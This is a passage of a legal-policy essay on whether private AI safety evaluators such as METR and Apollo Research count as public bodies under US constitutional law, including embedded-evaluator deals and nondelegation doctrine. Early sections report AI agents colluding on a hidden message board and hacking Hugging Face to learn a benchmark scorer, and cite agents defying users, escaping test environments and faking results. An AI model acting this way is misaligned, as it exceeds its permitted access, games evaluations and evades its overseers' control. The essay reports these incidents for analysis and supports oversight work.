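# The legal status of private bodies that evaluate AI safety in place of the state

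## Which private bodies test AI for safety, and what public work do they do?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as plan a cyberattack, or tends to act against its instructions. The companies that train advanced models, called developers or AI labs, run many of these tests themselves. They also give access to evaluators, which are outside bodies that test a model or examine the developer's safeguards. An auditor is an evaluator that checks for compliance with a stated standard. Most evaluators are companies or nonprofits, but some of their work resembles that of a drug regulator, an aircraft inspector or an accident investigator. Such private work is often described as a "quasi-public function", but this is not a legal category. An evaluator's rights, duties and liabilities depend on separate legal tests in the US, the EU and the UK.

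METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, investigated a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a shared message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

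In the United States, a federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, does this kind of work after an airliner crashes. It sets the scope of its own inquiry and can subpoena evidence. METR had neither power. OpenAI fixed the dates in scope, kept its own response and planned remedies out of the inquiry, and could strike non-public information from the text. It first offered two days on its premises, then invited the three researchers back twice, for six days in all. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues write that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that not wanting to deter future invitations affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, but a body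 with subpoena power would have had less reason to worry about future invitations. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked developers to let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of every serious incident. By then, METR had documented 44 cases of agents defying users, escaping test environments or faking results.

### Five arrangements

Arrangements for testing AI differ in how much public power stands behind the tester. In rising order:

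1. A developer tests its own model. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI describes outside evaluations as a supplement to those tests.
2. A developer hires an evaluator. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.
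3. A government contracts an evaluator. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, and in 2025 the Commission's AI Office invited bids for technical help with such assessments.
4. A government designates evaluators, which means that it formally recognises private bodies as qualified. If nobody may do the work without it, the designation is a licence. California's SB 813 rests on designation, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, has brought the debate over private verification to the federal level. US drafters call a designated or licensed evaluator an independent verification organization (IVO).
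5. A private organisation makes and enforces rules for an industry. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. Its rules would reach auditors first and developers only through them. A self-regulatory organization, which an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its own members, usually under a public agency, would reach developers directly.

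METR's work at OpenAI comes closest to that of a hired evaluator because OpenAI chose METR and set the terms, although METR took no fee. An evaluator's access does not increase with its public power: METR had no public power, but it read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

### The two government institutes

The closest public counterparts are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. Both were called AI Safety Institutes until 2025. They are clearly public bodies, but neither began with a statutory power to make developers hand over models, and both have relied on developers' agreement. The American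 institute's first arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, were voluntary.

In practice, that puts the two institutes in much the same position as the private evaluators. OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) list them alongside METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers that add a layer of validation for key risks. OpenAI gave its third-party assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. The European Commission has a stronger legal position because the AI Act lets it require access to a general-purpose model.

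Even a government institute may not control a test it takes part in. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded the roles of ten national and regional institutes in three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no published record of it running a model. The study relies on published documents, so it may have missed undocumented work. Its findings suggest that it is more useful to ask who controls the models, the computing power, the methods and the right to publish than whether an evaluator belongs to a government.

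### The promise of embedded evaluators

Developers made their largest offer on those points in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing frontier development and listed embedded evaluators as the first step. These are outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI, which he heads, on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as covering training, evaluation and deployment. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that also includes outside assessment.

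Until then, developers had tighter control over what evaluators could publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models, and each approved what non-public information METR could disclose. In the talks on the new arrangements, both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared leaking trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report.

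Anthropic moved first, naming Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The choice drew attention because the two companies already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Then, on 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools, but they have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions are justified. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a much smaller role. It reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to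 publish.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The daily work may well be similar, but the legal basis differs. A bank does not choose its examiners, who have a statutory right of entry, whereas METR has access because Anthropic consents to it.

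The first published result shows how relying on a developer's consent can limit what an evaluator publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to take the central judgement largely on METR's word.

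OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay in which six people will investigate whether models try to subvert their developer's control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, chiefly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role looks closer to contract work than to outside scrutiny. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents the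 programme as support for its commitments under the accord.

Whether this honours Altman's pledge is disputed. Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. Critics told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had fired, had been its technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

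Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors are credible and that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. This seems right, judging by the published terms, which also show how far a contract can shape what an evaluator publishes. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal.

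### Is safety evaluation normally the state's work?

Calling the work "quasi-public" assumes that a public authority would normally do or supervise it, but historically this has varied. Underwriters Laboratories, a private body, began testing electrical goods for American insurers in the 1890s. The US workplace safety agency still relies on private laboratories, which it recognises, to certify equipment. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a medicine may go on sale, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. In an earlier 2026 essay, which The Decoder summarises, Amodei took the FAA as his model and called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models.

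Even the public examples involve private labour. Drug companies pay for the trials on which the agency rules, and the FAA authorises manufacturers' employees to do some certification work for it. It therefore helps to break an audit into parts. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, most of them American, by who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. The regimes include those for aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three tasks. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

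Public involvement tended to be heavier where information was sensitive, verification was costly, risks were uncertain and third parties could be severely harmed, and also where the market had few firms. Advanced AI scores high on these measures, so the authors recommended that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance, security and tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The authors estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. They recorded who audits what but did not measure whether any regime worked, so the comparison shows what governments have tended to do, not necessarily what they should do.

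Brundage and colleagues argue that governments should not have to supply all the expertise, capacity and speed that the work demands, and that developers should not assess their own safety. They want an ecosystem of private auditors, for-profit and nonprofit, with deep access to confidential information. To keep the auditors honest, they propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer. Several of Brundage's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to do this auditing. That is a reason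 to read the case for private auditors with some care, but it does not refute the argument about government capacity.

The two papers, which share Robert Trager of Oxford as an author, agree on more than their titles suggest. Both accept private auditors and public oversight. They differ mainly on who should examine the inside of a model. Stein and colleagues would involve the state directly because the information is sensitive and the stakes are high, while Brundage and colleagues would trust private specialists if somebody polices them.

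*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that, according to the UK institute, AI evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe. This objection applies to public and private testers alike. A laboratory can certify a toaster, by contrast, because the ways toasters fail are well known. A government that required a model to pass AI evaluations before release would therefore be delegating a good deal of judgement as well as measurement.

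### Public for one purpose, private for another

A body is legally public if it is part of the state or if the law treats it as such for a given purpose, so an evaluator can be public for one purpose and private for another. One example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees company auditors in the United States and on which Brundage and colleagues modelled their proposal. Congress created it as a nonprofit corporation and provided that it was not a government agency. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court nonetheless treated it as part of the government for constitutional purposes, as both sides had accepted.

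Under US law, a private evaluator becomes a state actor when its conduct counts as the government's, and it must then respect constitutional rights. The private nondelegation doctrine bars the government from giving a private body governmental power without supervising it. A licensing scheme could violate this doctrine even if the licensed evaluators were not state actors. Separately, some private bodies share the government's immunity from lawsuits when they do its work.

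Under British human rights law, a private company that performs functions of a public nature is a functional public authority. It must respect human rights when performing those functions, but not in private acts such as renting an office. In the EU, a member state can authorise a private company as a notified body, which assesses whether products meet legal requirements and may charge manufacturers for the assessment. No court in any of the three jurisdictions has yet ruled on how these categories apply to an AI evaluator.

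"Public purpose", unlike all of these, means a benefit to the public at large that the law requires before it grants a body a particular status, a tax exemption or public money. A nonprofit evaluator can qualify for a tax exemption by serving a public purpose and still be an entirely private party when a developer sues it over a report.

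## When does US constitutional law treat a private evaluator as the government?

Most rights in the US Constitution are rights against the government. The First Amendment stops officials from censoring speech, and the Fourth stops them from searching people's homes and papers without good reason. The Fifth and Fourteenth forbid the federal government and the states to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a fair hearing. A private company does not breach the Constitution when it deletes a customer's posts, reads messages on its own servers or closes an account without a hearing, though it may breach a statute or a contract. The ban on slavery is one of the few provisions that apply directly to private conduct.

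Users whose conversations an evaluator reads would want it treated as a state actor so that the Fourth Amendment protects them, and a developer facing a damaging report might want the same so that it gets a hearing first. The evaluator, however, has a reason to stay private. In *Manhattan Cmty. Access Corp. v. Halleck*, Justice Kavanaugh (2019) wrote that the free speech guarantee constrains governmental actors and protects private ones. A nonprofit that criticises a model is exercising its own freedom of speech. If a court held that the nonprofit was a state actor, a developer could sue it, claiming that a hostile report was official retaliation for the developer's opinions.

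The term "state actor" covers federal as well as state conduct. Kavanaugh gave three examples of how a private body becomes one: it performs a function that only governments have traditionally performed, the government compels it to act, or the government acts jointly with it. Courts have also relied on close ties between officials and a private body, and on the government's creation and control of a corporation. *Lights, Camera, State Action*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, describes the case law as piecemeal. Any conclusion about AI evaluators still has to rest on analogy with older cases.

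### Work that only governments have done

*Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, describes the leading case on public functions, decided in 1974. A private utility cut off Catherine Jackson's power in York, Pennsylvania, claiming that she had not paid and had tampered with her meter. She argued that due process entitled her to notice, a hearing and a chance to pay. The state licensed the utility and regulated it in detail, and the utility had nearly a local monopoly, but the Supreme Court still ruled against Jackson by six votes to three.

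Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion has shaped the law since. He asked whether the state was closely enough connected to the particular act, here the disconnection, for a court to treat that act as the state's own. A body can therefore be a state actor in one thing it does and private in the rest. Supplying an essential service did not make the utility a state actor, because the public function test covers only powers "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State". His examples were running elections, a company town and a municipal park. Pennsylvania had placed the duty to supply electricity on the utilities rather than itself. Rehnquist added that the case would have been quite different if the state had delegated a power associated with sovereignty, such as taking private land for public use.

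In *Halleck*, the Court applied the test to a nonprofit that New York City had chosen to run Manhattan's public access television channels. The nonprofit broadcast a film by two producers that accused it of neglecting East Harlem, received complaints about the film and eventually suspended both producers from its services. They sued for violation of their free speech rights and lost, five to four. Cable companies, charities, churches, schools and libraries had all run such channels, so government had never been the only one to do this work. The producers also described the function more broadly, as running a public forum for speech, but private bodies do that too.

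*Halleck* also bears on laws that would designate evaluators. The producers relied on the fact that the city had designated the nonprofit for the job. According to Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a summary of the ruling, the Court compared that designation to a licence, a contract or a government-granted monopoly. None of these makes a private body a state actor unless it performs a traditional, exclusive public function. *First Amendment Leading Case* (2019), a Harvard Law Review comment, notes that almost no function meets that test, and that the precedents mostly involve running elections and company towns.

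AI evaluation would probably fail both the "traditional" and the "exclusive" parts of the test. It is too new to be a traditional government function, and it has never been exclusive to government. Developers test their own models, and outside researchers were testing frontier models before either the British or the American government institute existed. A lawyer could describe the function more broadly, for example as protecting the public from dangerous technology. *Halleck* suggests that a court would respond by looking for private bodies that also do this, and Underwriters Laboratories is one.

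Rehnquist's remark about sovereignty could help a developer if Congress gave an evaluator the final decision on whether a model may be released. Measuring whether a model can plan a cyberattack is technical work, but forbidding a company to release the model is closer to an exercise of state power, so the developer would have a much better argument that the evaluator was acting as the government. The developer would still have difficulty with the word "traditionally", because no American government has a long history of licensing AI models. The law would also be subject to the separate limits on delegation to private bodies.

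Critics say that this test lets governments shed constitutional duties by outsourcing. The ACLU's case page on *Halleck* (2019) framed the dispute as whether a government can escape constitutional limits by privatising a programme while still dictating how the private operator runs it. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with three colleagues in *Halleck*, argued that the city owed speakers certain duties and still owed them after it handed the channels to a nonprofit. In *Jackson*, Justice Marshall had already complained that the public function cases were meant to look past a state's choice to work through private parties. Justice Douglas objected that the majority had dismissed the utility's ties to the state one by one instead of weighing them together.

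An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation takes the objection further, suggesting that on Kavanaugh's reasoning even running elections might no longer count as an exclusively governmental function. Public employees are arguably no longer the only people who do that work, and private organisations elect their own officers. If so, the more a government outsources a function, the less likely a court is to call it exclusively governmental.

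Kavanaugh replied that treating a body as a state actor because the state regulates it heavily would be circular and would endanger individual liberty and private enterprise. The concern about liberty is real for evaluators, whose value depends partly on their freedom to criticise. Volokh (2023) replies differently in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*. He accepts that the state action doctrine makes privatisation easier, because it takes some private delegates outside some constitutional limits. But he thinks courts should look for specific defects, which public bodies can also have, such as an overly broad grant of power, too little political control or a decision-maker with money at stake.

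These replies are more convincing for developers than for users. A developer that hires an evaluator can negotiate the terms, and if a law makes the evaluator's verdict binding, the developer can challenge the government that enforces it. A user whose conversations the evaluator reads is not a party to the contract and may never learn of it, so that user would have to establish state action by one of the other routes.

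### Government orders and professional judgement

A private decision can count as the government's if the government forced it. The leading case is *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), about New York nursing homes that planned to move patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to facilities offering less care. The patients wanted notice and a hearing before any transfer. The state licensed the homes, paid the medical bills of more than 90 per cent of their patients and adjusted its payments after each move. The Supreme Court still found no state action in the transfers, because doctors and administrators had made the decisions on medical grounds, under professional standards that the state had not set. The state would be responsible only if it had coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the law must treat the choice as the state's.

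If a statute requires an evaluator to assess a model but doesn't dictate the conclusion, the evaluator is in much the same position as those doctors. Its verdict is a professional judgement, even if the law requires every developer to obtain an evaluation. That would change if an agency wrote the test, set the pass mark and told the evaluator to fail any model below it, because the evaluator would then be applying the government's decision.

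A regulator's approval of a private practice is less likely than an order to make it state action. In *Jackson*, the utility had filed its general terms with the state commission, including its right to cut off customers who did not pay. The commission let the clause stand without considering it. Rehnquist held that even express approval would not turn the utility's practice into state action unless the commission had ordered it. Marshall thought this broke sharply with earlier cases. Under Rehnquist's rule, an agency could approve an evaluator's testing methods without becoming responsible for each result.

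*American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance v. Sullivan* (1999) extended this reasoning to a scheme that closely resembles third-party AI auditing. Pennsylvania let insurers withhold payment for an injured worker's treatment while a private review organisation decided whether the treatment was reasonable and necessary. Workers sued, arguing that the insurers had stopped their benefits on the state's behalf. The Court disagreed because the law allowed insurers to withhold payment but did not require it.

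The insurers won, but the Court remarked that a review organisation's own decision, like a judge's, might properly count as state action. The remark was not necessary to the result, so it does not bind other courts. It is still one of the most useful hints in the case law for an AI evaluator, because the review organisations were private professionals whose rulings on disputes sent by the state had legal effect. An evaluator whose certificate decided whether a developer could release a model would be more like the review organisations than the insurers.

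### Contracts and constitutional duties

Public money does not make a contractor part of the government. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), a private school in Massachusetts took pupils referred by public authorities and in some years received as much as 99 per cent of its budget from public funds. It dismissed several staff members, who claimed that it had punished them for their speech and denied them due process. The Supreme Court held that even total dependence on public contracts did not turn the school's acts into acts of the state. The state had shown little interest in the school's staffing, and teaching such pupils had never been exclusively a government function.

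Under this ruling, a private evaluator that works for an agency such as CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could probably dismiss a researcher for criticising its methods without violating the First Amendment, even if all its income came from the federal government. The researcher might still have a claim under employment law.

A private contractor can count as the government when it takes over something the Constitution requires the government to do. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), a North Carolina prisoner accused a doctor of deliberately neglecting his torn Achilles tendon. The doctor was a private physician who treated inmates at the prison hospital under a part-time contract. The Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment, requires states to provide medical care to the people they imprison, and the prisoner could not go to another doctor. The Supreme Court held that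 the doctor was acting for the state when he treated inmates, whatever the form of his employment.

Few AI evaluators do work of that kind, because the Constitution does not require any government to test commercial models. Exceptions could arise where the government itself uses AI. If a state cut disability benefits on the advice of a model and hired a company to hear the appeals, that company would be carrying out the state's duty to give a fair hearing. A laboratory that had only measured the model's error rate would have a good argument that it had not taken over that duty.

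### Officials inside the organisation

Courts sometimes treat a private body as a state actor because it is closely entwined with public officials. *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001) is the main example. The nominally private association regulated school sport and had penalised a private school for breaking its recruiting rules. Public schools made up 84 per cent of its members, and their officials largely ran it. Members of the state board of education sat on its governing bodies without a vote, and the association's staff could join the state pension scheme. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the association was a state actor.

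The Court had reached the opposite result in *NCAA v. Tarkanian* (1988), also by five to four. The NCAA, the private association that governs American college sport, investigated the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, found violations and threatened further penalties unless the university suspended its basketball coach, Jerry Tarkanian. The university, as a public body, owed him due process, but the Court held that the NCAA did not. The NCAA's members came from many states, so no single state controlled it. It had no subpoena power and could not discipline the coach itself, and the university had opposed it during the investigation.

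*Tarkanian* is the closer parallel for most evaluators. METR had no power to compel evidence when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and it could not have punished anyone. If a state attorney general had sued OpenAI based on METR's report, the lawsuit would have been government action, but the report would probably still have been private action. *Brentwood* would become relevant if many officials sat on an evaluator's board, public agencies made up most of its membership and its staff received public employees' benefits. A few advisers on loan from a ministry would involve the government much less.

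### Corporations the government creates

An organisation can also be part of the government itself, and courts then need not ask who ordered each decision. Congress created Amtrak, the passenger railway, as a corporation and stated in the law that it was not a government agency. Amtrak refused to let an artist, Michael Lebron, put up a political display on a billboard at New York's Pennsylvania Station, and he claimed that this breached his free speech rights. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for the purposes of that claim.

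The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) lists the three elements on which the ruling rested: Congress created Amtrak by statute, it did so to advance governmental objectives, and the government kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors. Amtrak's label in the statute did not settle its constitutional status.

In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), freight railways challenged Amtrak's role in writing performance standards for passenger trains. The Court again held that Amtrak was governmental, this time for purposes of the separation of powers. Besides the board, it considered that Congress and the President had defined Amtrak's mission, specified many of its daily operations, imposed transparency rules and in practice set its budget. According to the Congressional Research Service, the decision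 led some courts to weigh factors beyond the three in *Lebron*. Whether FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers, counts as governmental depends partly on whether a court considers those additional factors.

METR and Apollo Research would fail the first *Lebron* element because private founders, not a statute, created them. The nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could meet all three elements if Congress created it and let officials choose most of its board. The First Amendment would then apply to it, even if the statute called it private.

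### The nonprofit that opened an email

The most instructive case for evaluators that handle users' data is a criminal appeal from Kansas, *United States of America v. Walter E. Ackerman* (Gorsuch, 2016). Judge Gorsuch wrote the opinion for the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kansas and five other states. He has since joined the Supreme Court, where he voted with the majority in *Halleck* (U.S. Supreme Court, docket *No. 17-1702*).

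AOL, an internet company, used an automated filter to compare images in its customers' emails with images its staff had identified as child pornography. The filter matched one of four images attached to an email from Walter Ackerman. AOL stopped the email and sent it with a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as federal law required. An analyst at the centre, a nonprofit corporation, opened the email without a warrant, viewed all four images and alerted police. Ackerman argued that this was an unconstitutional search. In response, the government relied partly on the centre's status as a private body.

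Gorsuch held that the centre was a governmental entity, mainly because Congress had given it powers that no other private body had. Internet companies had to report known child pornography to the centre or face penalties. The centre had to forward every report to federal law enforcement. Once the centre confirmed receipt, the company had to preserve the evidence as though a government agency had asked. The centre's staff could also knowingly receive and examine such images, which would expose anyone else to prosecution.

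The centre's structure supported the same conclusion. Statutes required it to perform more than a dozen functions. The federal government provided up to 75 per cent of its budget, excluding donations in kind. Almost a quarter of its board represented government agencies or law enforcement, and FBI staff and other officers worked in its building. Unlike at Amtrak, the government did not control a majority of the board, so a court that insisted on all three *Lebron* elements might have decided otherwise. The centre replied that private people had founded it, but Gorsuch saw no reason why Congress could not turn a private body into a public one.

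He reached the same result by a second route. Even a private body becomes the government's agent in a particular search if it acts with the government's consent and at least partly to further the government's purpose. It can be paid and still be an agent, as a lawyer who charges by the hour is. The government does not have to order the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test some employees for drugs and permitted them to test others. The Supreme Court held that the government had encouraged and taken part in the optional tests enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply to them too. An evaluator could meet this test much more easily than Rehnquist's in *Jackson*, under which permission was not enough.

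Gorsuch distinguished the centre from ordinary licence holders. Doctors, lawyers and accountants hold state licences without becoming public bodies, and an earlier Tenth Circuit ruling, *United States v. Poe* (2009), had treated bounty hunters in a regulated industry as private. Congress, however, had given the centre's special powers "to a single entity and no other". An AI evaluator would look more like the accountants if it were one of several bodies designated under rules open to any qualified applicant. A sole national clearing house for AI incidents would be closer to the centre if developers had to send it users' data or face a fine.

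### An embedded evaluator that reports users to the police

Suppose a developer gives an embedded evaluator access to users' conversations, and the evaluator's staff notice some that seem to describe crimes and pass them to the police. The example is hypothetical, since METR's arrangement with Anthropic excludes customer data. Whether constitutional law treats the evaluator as the government depends on why the staff read the conversations and who wanted them to.

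**(a) The evaluator acts on its own initiative.** It is almost certainly private, so the Fourth Amendment does not apply to its reading of users' conversations, however intrusive. The Constitution also does not require it to give users due process or freedom of speech, although privacy statutes and its contract may limit what it can disclose. The Fourth Amendment still binds the police. Under the "private search" rule, which Gorsuch discusses, officers may generally repeat a search that a private party has already done, but they need their own legal basis to go further. If the evaluator read one conversation and handed over a user's whole history, the police could not assume they were free to read the rest.

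The answer becomes less certain if referrals become routine. Gorsuch cites an earlier Tenth Circuit test under which courts consider whether the government knew of and acquiesced in the search, and whether the searcher meant to help law enforcement. An evaluator that reports crimes plainly means to help. If officers began telling it what to look for, or came to rely on weekly reports from it, a court could find that the government had acquiesced as well.

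**(b) The evaluator has a contract with a federal agency.** The contract alone is weak evidence that the evaluator acts as the government, as *Rendell-Baker* shows. If the agency paid only for measurements of how well a model resists misuse, and the evaluator came across a crime and reported it, the evaluator could fairly argue that the report was its own act. A court could reasonably disagree, particularly if the agency knew that such reports were likely.

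If the contract called for the evaluator to search conversations for evidence of crimes and send what it found to the government, the evaluator would very probably be the government's agent in that search. The Fourth Amendment would then apply, and the government would need a warrant or a recognised exception. The evaluator would still act as a private body in the rest of its work, such as choosing its staff and publishing its opinions of the model. Due process would apply only if the evaluator also had power to take something from users, such as access to an account to which they had a legal claim.

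**(c) A statute requires it.** The answer would depend on exactly what the statute required. AOL had to report child pornography that it knew about, but the trial court held that AOL was not a government actor, and the appeals court did not overturn that finding. If a law required evaluators to report crimes they happened to discover, their reading of conversations might likewise count as private action. If the law required them to read conversations in search of crimes, that compulsion would almost certainly make the Fourth Amendment apply. In *Skinner*, the government conceded that it applied to the compulsory drug tests.

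A statute that compelled evaluators to report lawful opinions would also raise a First Amendment claim. If it gave one evaluator exclusive powers, public funding and a long list of official duties, a court following *Ackerman* could treat that evaluator as governmental even outside the search at issue.

A search can be lawful even when the Fourth Amendment applies. The Supreme Court upheld the warrantless tests in *Skinner* because their purpose was railway safety. It rejected a similar justification in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), where a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to police. A statute under which evaluators read conversations to find flaws in a model would be easier to defend than one written to catch users breaking the law.

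In (b) and (c), the user would also have to show a reasonable expectation of privacy in words already shared with an AI company. Gorsuch left that question open for email, noting that the answer could depend on how often the company looked at messages and whether customers knew. The trial court then decided it against Ackerman. In his second appeal, *United States of America v. Walter Ackerman* (2020), the Tenth Circuit left the question unresolved. It assumed that the centre had violated his rights but still allowed the evidence, because the centre had reasonably relied on the statutes governing its work and, as of 2013, no court had held it to be governmental. The same reasoning would apply to the first defendant who objects to a search by an AI evaluator, if the evaluator had reasonably relied on a statute.

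## How much power may the US government hand to a private body?

Even if a private body is not a state actor, the private nondelegation doctrine limits the power that the government may give it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government may use private bodies only if they "function subordinately to" a federal agency that has authority over their activities and monitors them. The people subject to a private body's power usually bring these suits. If they win, the court strikes down the grant of power, even if the private body has used it well.

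The doctrine rests on the separation of powers and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress and executive power to the President, and neither may let a private body use that power unsupervised. Due process protects a business from regulation by its own competitors. Agency control satisfies the separation of powers but may not satisfy due process, which depends on whether the decision-makers have money at stake. The federal separation of powers does not bind the states, but due process does, and state constitutions can also limit delegation.

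### From coal prices to telephone fees

The doctrine took shape in two coal cases. The first, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), concerned a federal law that let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours with the mine workers and bound smaller producers to those terms without their agreement. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave private people power over others in the same business whose interests might conflict with theirs. The Court held that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process.

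Congress amended the law so that regional boards of producers proposed minimum coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The producers on the boards still had money at stake, but the commission set the prices.

The modern leading case is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecom carriers must pay into a fund that helps make service available nationwide at reasonable rates. A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, projects the fund's expenses and the carriers' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those figures to set the carriers' contributions. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court found it sufficient that the recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so,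 regardless of how freely given". An agency therefore needs the legal power to reject a private body's recommendations, but it does not have to show that it often uses that power.

The Court also relied on other controls. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can review its actions from scratch, and the company makes no policy. The Court did not say which of these controls were essential. It described prior approval as sufficient, which left open whether a private body may act without it if an agency can review the action afterwards.

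### The horseracing litigation

The federal appeals courts have disagreed on this question in a dispute over horse racing. In 2020, after several scandals, Congress replaced differing state rules with the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act. The Act gave the main role to a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, whose board has four members from the industry and five from outside. The Authority writes national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. It can investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises, impose fines and bans, and sue in federal court for an injunction.

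A second private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, handles doping cases for the Authority. *Off to the Races* (2026), by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes how a case proceeds. The Unit takes blood and urine samples from horses, sometimes without warning. If a horse tests positive, the Unit can charge the trainer, who may be liable even without knowing of the exposure. The trainer can accept the charge or contest it before an arbitrator the Authority and the Unit choose together.

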